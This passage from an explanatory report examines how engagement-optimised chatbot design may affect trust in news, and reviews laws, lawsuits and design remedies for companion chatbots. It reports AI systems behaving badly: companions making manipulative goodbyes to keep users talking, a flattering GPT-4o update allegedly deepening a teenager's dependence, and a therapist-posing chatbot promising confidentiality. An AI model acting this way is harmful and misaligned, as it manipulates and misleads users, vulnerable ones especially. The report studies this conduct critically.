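Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's media director, predicts a broader effect in MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*: "When people don't know what to trust, they end up trusting nothing at all." This is his opinion, since the audit did not measure trust, but experiments on fakes provide some support for a milder version of his claim.

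Doubt can be an improvement if people direct it at false stories. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) shows how trust can rise or fall without people getting better at telling true stories from false ones. Participants rated true and fake articles about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). South Africans gave an average rating of 3.45, and people from other countries gave 3.04. The South Africans were better at recognising the true articles and worse at recognising the fakes, as one would expect if they believed more of what they read.

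When most news is true, general doubt makes people reject more true stories than false ones. Suppose that 95 of the 100 stories someone reads in a month are true. If a warning makes her reject another 10% of both the true and the false stories, she will lose an average of 9.5 true beliefs and avoid 0.5 false ones.

Warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos of real people, seem to reduce trust in videos generally. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found in two experiments that warned participants were no better at spotting manipulated videos but were more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people doubt them whether or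 not they were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

A fake can also reduce trust without convincing anyone. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 British adults versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave people uncertain than to mislead them, and uncertain people trusted news on social media less. The link between uncertainty and lower trust is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty.

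Some extra caution is reasonable, because people can't easily tell when AI has written a fake. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants trusted fake articles by AI and by human writers equally, except on vaccines, where they trusted AI's anti-vaccine articles more. AI may therefore matter more because it makes fakes easier to produce in large numbers than because it makes them more convincing.

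### A German newspaper's experiment

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) measured people's behaviour as well as what they said. They worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, which showed a randomly chosen group of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones.

These readers became more worried about misinformation, by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news fell by 0.1, including their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. But their daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% soon after the experiment. Five months later, 1.1% more of the subscribers in this group had kept their subscriptions, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

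The researchers attribute this to reliable sources becoming more valuable as unreliable material spreads. Someone who trusts every newspaper a little less may still think the gap in reliability between a good one and a random website has widened. This result is awkward for people who study trust, because from a survey alone they would have concluded that the experiment harmed the newspaper.

The result probably doesn't apply to everyone. The participants already read a serious newspaper, and the quiz may have reminded them why. People without such a source might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news. The experiment was also about photographs, and a user who discovers errors in a chatbot's answers might go to a newspaper or just to another chatbot.

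### The chain from a design feature to trust

The claim that engagement-optimised design damages trust in information combines three claims: that a feature makes people use a chatbot more, that the extra use changes what they believe, and that those beliefs change whom they trust. The table summarises the evidence for each step and includes two shortcuts that skip some of them.

| Link | Status | Closest evidence | What is missing |
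|---|---|---|---|
| Feature to use | Tested | Meta's A/B tests of its characters, and experiments on replies to a goodbye | Effects of most single features over months |
| Use to belief | Indirectly supported | Chatbots told to persuade or flatter changed people's opinions | Whether extra use caused by a feature makes beliefs less accurate |
| Belief to trust in news | Indirectly supported | The German experiment, in which concern about fakes lowered trust | Whether a false belief picked up from a chatbot does the same |
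| Feature to trust in the chatbot | Tested | People trusted a flattering chatbot more than a critical one | Whether the extra trust lasts |
| Use to fewer visits to news, and then to trust | Indirectly supported | Fewer clicks with AI summaries, and more trust after following news accounts | An experiment that removes news |
| Feature to trust in news | Untested | None | The whole experiment |

The second link is weaker than it may seem. Experiments on flattery and persuasion changed the content of the answers, but the chain depends on people spending more time with chatbots. More time with an accurate chatbot could leave someone better informed.

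The third link could also work in either direction. For example, a chatbot might tell a man that his city has cancelled a tram line, while his local newspaper reports that construction will start in May. If he trusts the chatbot, he may decide that the newspaper is careless or hiding something. If he later sees the line being built, he will probably lose some trust in the chatbot and none in the newspaper.

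Even if every link holds, the total effect may be small. Suppose a feature raises use by 0.2 standard deviations, and at each of the two remaining links, a change of one standard deviation in the cause changes the outcome by 0.2. The effect on trust would then be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008 standard deviations. The shortcuts could add to this, and a few heavy users could be affected much more than the average.

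### An experiment on the whole chain

No published study appears to have tested whether a chatbot's design features affect trust in the news media. Among the closest studies, the social media experiments changed feeds but mostly measured political outcomes, and the German experiment examined the effect of a belief about fakes rather than of a product.

A suitable experiment would give a free assistant for three months to people who already ask chatbots about the news. The researchers would train two versions of the same model, one to make users write back and the other to give accurate answers. Both versions would have the same search tool. Half the users of each version would also see teasers at the end of answers. This design would separate the effect of using a less accurate chatbot from the effect of spending more time with one.

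Fact-checkers would grade a sample of the assistant's real answers, so the researchers would not have to plant false ones. Every month, participants would judge true and false statements about recent events, and say how much they trusted the assistant, several named newspapers and news in general. A browser extension would record their visits to news sites, since the German readers' behaviour contradicted what they said about trust. Near the end, the researchers would show a random half of the participants which of the answers they had received were wrong, and whether the newspaper named in each had made the mistake.

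The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.1, like the fall in trust in Germany, would take about 1,570 people in each group. Because half of all participants would get each version of the model and half would see teasers, the same 3,140 or so people could test both features. If 61% dropped out, as in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, the researchers would have to recruit about 8,000 people, and university teams have run larger trials.

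Detecting an effect of 0.008 would take about 245,000 people in each group, which only a company could manage. A university team could still determine whether the effect is large enough to worry about in the short run. It could also use a smaller sample to learn whether people who discover an error blame the chatbot or the newspaper, because that effect should be much larger.

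## Laws, lawsuits and design changes meant to limit these features

Since 2025 several governments have made rules for chatbots that act as companions, and families have sued the companies that make these chatbots. Most of the rules concern children, self-harm and emotional dependence, and very few concern the accuracy of what a chatbot writes.

### Laws on manipulation and companion chatbots

The EU's AI Act has the broadest ban but also the highest threshold for a violation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

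A companion that answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you" might meet every condition except significant harm. In the farewell experiments, that reply kept people for about 26 seconds longer than a neutral one, which is too little to count. A regulator would have to show that such messages add up to significant harm over months, and that evidence doesn't exist yet. It is also debatable whether "purposefully" covers habits that a model picked up in training. The law firm Goodwin (2025) concluded that most chatbots face minimal obligations under the Act.

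California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, avoids arguments about manipulation by regulating a type of product. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage use, but legislators removed that provision, so the law doesn't restrict streaks, teasers or messages that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

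New York's law took effect two months before California's. It defines an AI companion as software that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Users of any age must get a reminder every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

China's rules on human-like AI services come closer to regulating engagement itself. The draft the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services to create emotional dependence or replace human contact. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. That last rule would cover most of the manipulative farewells researchers found in American apps.

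### Proposed laws on "addictive design"

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, which is older than the attention economy (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

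Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), companies would have to let users turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so. Including foreseeable effects matters a great deal for chatbots, because it might cover decisions that a test of purpose alone might excuse. For example, OpenAI probably never set out to make GPT-4o flattering, but it released the April 2025 update after its own testers had called the model too eager to keep conversations going.

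The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company could then break consumer law by manipulating someone into staying, even if it sold them nothing.

Another provision, Article 10, bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It applies to every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A blacklist of ten practices includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. That entry could cover an AI companion that asks a departing user three times to stay, although its drafters may have been thinking of cancellation screens.

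The proposal's protection for lonely people is less clear. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But the proposal requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and ordinary loneliness may not qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that loneliness or exhaustion can change how people respond to commercial pressure.

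The KIDS Act would stop providers of AI companions and general conversational chatbots from simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A provider could measure attachment after four weeks, as Kirk and colleagues did, but someone would have to decide what level is too high.

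In the United States, Becca Balint, a Democrat from Vermont, introduced the US House of Representatives' *Addictive Design Act of 2026* in July. It would ban chatbots with addictive design features for anyone under 18. It defines such a feature as an element designed to mimic human behaviour, build an emotional relationship or keep the user using the chatbot. Six examples follow:

- typing bubbles
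- avatars
- storing and using personal information from earlier conversations
- requiring more engagement or payment to continue a conversation
- keeping a conversation going for longer than two hours
- impersonating a real person, living or dead

This list doesn't match the evidence well. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, memory made little difference to attachment, and nobody seems to have tested whether typing bubbles make people use a chatbot more. The list also omits teasers, which worked best in the farewell experiments, although the general definition would cover them if a company had designed them to prolong use.

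The penalty is also hard to predict. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports a maximum of $5,000 for each affected minor, but the bill sets $5,000 per violation and counts a related series of events as one violation. A company that offered avatars to 100,000 children might owe $500 million if the penalty applies to each child, but $5,000 if the offers count as one violation.

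The bill's most useful part may be its data rule. Companies would have to give anonymised records to universities that receive research grants under the bill, or pay up to $10 million for each refusal. Researchers could use those records to see whose use rises sharply after a new feature appears, which outsiders can't see now.

| Text | What it targets | Whom it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
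| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Everyone | In force since February 2025 |
| New York companion law | Companions without reminders or a suicide procedure | All users | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | The same, plus missing break reminders for minors | All users, with extra rules for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Dependence as a design goal, obstructed exits | All users, with extra rules for minors | First published in draft in December 2025 |
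| US Addictive Design Act | Human-like cues and features that prolong use | Under-18s | Introduced in July 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act | Simulated relationships likely to create dependence | Minors | Proposed in September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Deceptive interfaces, features that encourage compulsive use | All consumers | Proposed in November 2026 |

Neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when the Commission published it. Goodwin had expected it to become law in late 2027 at the earliest, and its rules would apply a year later.

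Congress is considering several competing bills. In April, senators introduced the CHATBOT Act, which centres on parental controls. A separate bill restricting chatbots for children left its committee by 22 votes to 0, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. A House bill from July would require developers to assess regularly whether their products foster emotional dependence, according to Whitford's *Tailored design, privacy rules drive latest US chatbot bill* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

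### Lawsuits that treat a chatbot as a defective product

Families have mostly relied on older law. In much of the United States, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective design if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. It can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger it knew of. The theory suits these cases because it focuses on the design choices that made harmful messages likely rather than on any single message. A claim about words alone would face bigger obstacles, because American law largely shields websites from liability for what their users post and the First Amendment protects much harmful speech.

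The best-known case against Character.AI began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son had become dependent on one of its characters before he died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its replies, and declined at that stage to rule that the replies were protected speech. Courts assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app had harmed him. Character.AI and Google, the other main defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury will decide whether it did.

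Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that GPT-4o's memory, human-like manner and constant validation were design defects that deepened his reliance on ChatGPT and cut him off from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use.

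In cases like these, it should be fairly easy to show that a safer design existed. Flourish never responded manipulatively when users said goodbye, and some models flatter much less than others. Causation is harder to prove, because families have to persuade a jury that the design was probably a substantial factor in one person's death. Experiments that measure small average effects over a few weeks provide little evidence of that. A complete chat log may be more persuasive in court, despite its limits as proof of cause.

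### The social media trials of 2026

Social media companies faced juries over such features before AI companies did. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications rather than particular posts. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm to her mental health and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

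That month a New Mexico jury also ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The case was mainly about child sexual exploitation and what Meta had told the public about safety, so it is weaker evidence for claims about addiction.

The Los Angeles verdict showed that a jury can hold a company responsible for design without blaming the content. The verdict concerned one woman and does not bind other courts. It also does not establish how often these features cause harm, because the jurors decided only what was more likely than not in her case. Lawyers for chatbot users may have an easier task in one respect, because a chatbot's maker cannot argue that somebody else wrote the words. But if the words themselves caused the harm, the company can more plausibly describe the case as an attack on speech.

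### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million of debt and blamed high development costs. The lawsuits may have added to its difficulties, but no court ruling forced it to close. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, and people with claims usually have to wait with other creditors to be paid.

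The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for certain assets, including a licence to some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the app has 21 million accounts, so the winning bid is about $1.50 per account. The sale still needed the court's approval.

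State attorneys general wanted the judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before any bankruptcy sale of Character.AI, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. Their filing cites a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to the data used to train its models. Character.AI says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. This leaves Jones's question open, because the sale includes the models, which may have been trained on those users' conversations.

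The sale also shows a limit of lawsuits as a remedy. A court can make a solvent company pay or change its product, but this app will keep running under a new owner.

### Whether reminders, limits and switches work

Governments have mostly chosen break reminders, which are easy to add and check. No published trial seems to show that these reminders reduce compulsive chatbot use. Reminders set at three-hour intervals also miss many heavy users. A teenager who has six 40-minute conversations a day spends four hours with a companion chatbot, but if the clock restarts with each conversation, she will never see a reminder.

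Layout can weaken a reminder further. The Center for Democracy and Technology criticised ChatGPT's break prompt for making "keep chatting" far more prominent than the option to leave, but a law that requires only a reminder would permit this design. OpenAI could easily measure the layout's effect by swapping the two buttons for a random group of users.

Few users need to be told that a chatbot is a machine, and a label saying so had no measurable effect in the experiment on warning labels. That experiment covered one conversation with ordinary adults, so it can't rule out a benefit for someone who has begun to believe that a companion chatbot is conscious. A blunt reminder might also upset a person who confides in a chatbot because nobody else is available.

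Time limits have better evidence behind them, though it comes from social media. People in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues cut their use with daily limits that they chose in advance and usually couldn't override immediately, whereas anyone can dismiss a break reminder with a tap. This evidence may not apply to limits that a company or government imposes. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, but it is not known how many of them moved to another app. The posts by Reddit users who felt addicted suggest that what replaces the chatbot matters more than losing access to it.

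The Digital Fairness Act relies on users to turn off attention-maximising features themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the European Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She expects the settings to be confusing and people to learn to click through them, as with cookie banners. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action, 58% preferred to have to opt in to such features, but this figure excludes everyone who opposed action.

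Defaults usually matter more than whether people have a choice, as automatic enrolment in savings plans shows. An off switch would mostly help people who already know they have a problem and look for the setting. Making these features opt-in would also protect people who have never thought about it, and those who want a streak or an affectionate character could still have one.

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives some support for making AI products less human-like by default. A company that made this change could expect users to become less attached without the product becoming less helpful, but users would not necessarily be healthier. The people most likely to opt in to human-like features may also be those most inclined to become attached.

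Of these remedies, a plain goodbye has the most direct evidence, which comes from the farewell experiments. The benefit to each user is tiny, but the drawbacks are also tiny, and it is hard to think of anything useful a user would lose.

### Objections to the rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, calls "addictive design" a made-up category. ITIF (2026) argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a law against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television. ITIF is right that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that good trials of single features are missing, but consumer law doesn't normally require a diagnosis. A regulator can object to a pre-ticked insurance box without proving that anyone is ill. The time people spend against their own intentions,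 which Allcott and colleagues measured, is also a loss.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger, particularly against the Addictive Design Act. "Mimicking human behavior" could describe any chatbot that writes in full sentences and says "I". The Digital Fairness Act's wording is better because it depends on effects a company could foresee, but companies would still have to guess when a popular feature becomes compulsive. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked examples, as it has done for the current law on unfair practices.

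Free-speech objections to these laws arise mainly in the United States. Courts there are generally more willing to accept a short factual notice than a ban on particular words, so requiring a chatbot to state "this is an AI" is legally safer than forbidding a character to say that it will miss you. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to show a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. The Addictive Design Act seems to have been drafted with this test in mind, because its findings describe the protection of young people as a compelling interest and restricting their access as "the only effective means" of addressing the risk. Yet the same bill sets aside $3 million for research on how chatbots affect young people and creates a task force to recommend ways of reducing the risk, so a court might reasonably doubt that Congress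 had grounds to rule out other measures.

Users would also lose features they like. The ban on storing and using personal information would stop a teenager's homework assistant from remembering which topics she finds difficult, and possibly that she has a nut allergy. Companies would need to know who is under 18, so adults might have to prove their age. The bill would require companies to delete data from age checks within 24 hours, which would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it.

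The last objection is that rules against dependence do little for accuracy. A company could show every user a reminder every three hours, remove avatars and typing bubbles, and still train its model to agree with people. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update would not have violated SB 243. Restricting features for minors also leaves out adults, who were the subjects of nearly all the experiments on sycophancy and many of the reported cases of delusion. The Digital Fairness Act's ban on manipulative interfaces covers adults, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's sentences count as part of its interface.

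A law requiring AI products to give true answers would need an official to decide what is true, so lawmakers have good reason to be cautious. They could instead require companies to test each new version for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to publish the results. This would let users, journalists and rival companies see which models are sycophantic without regulating the content of answers.
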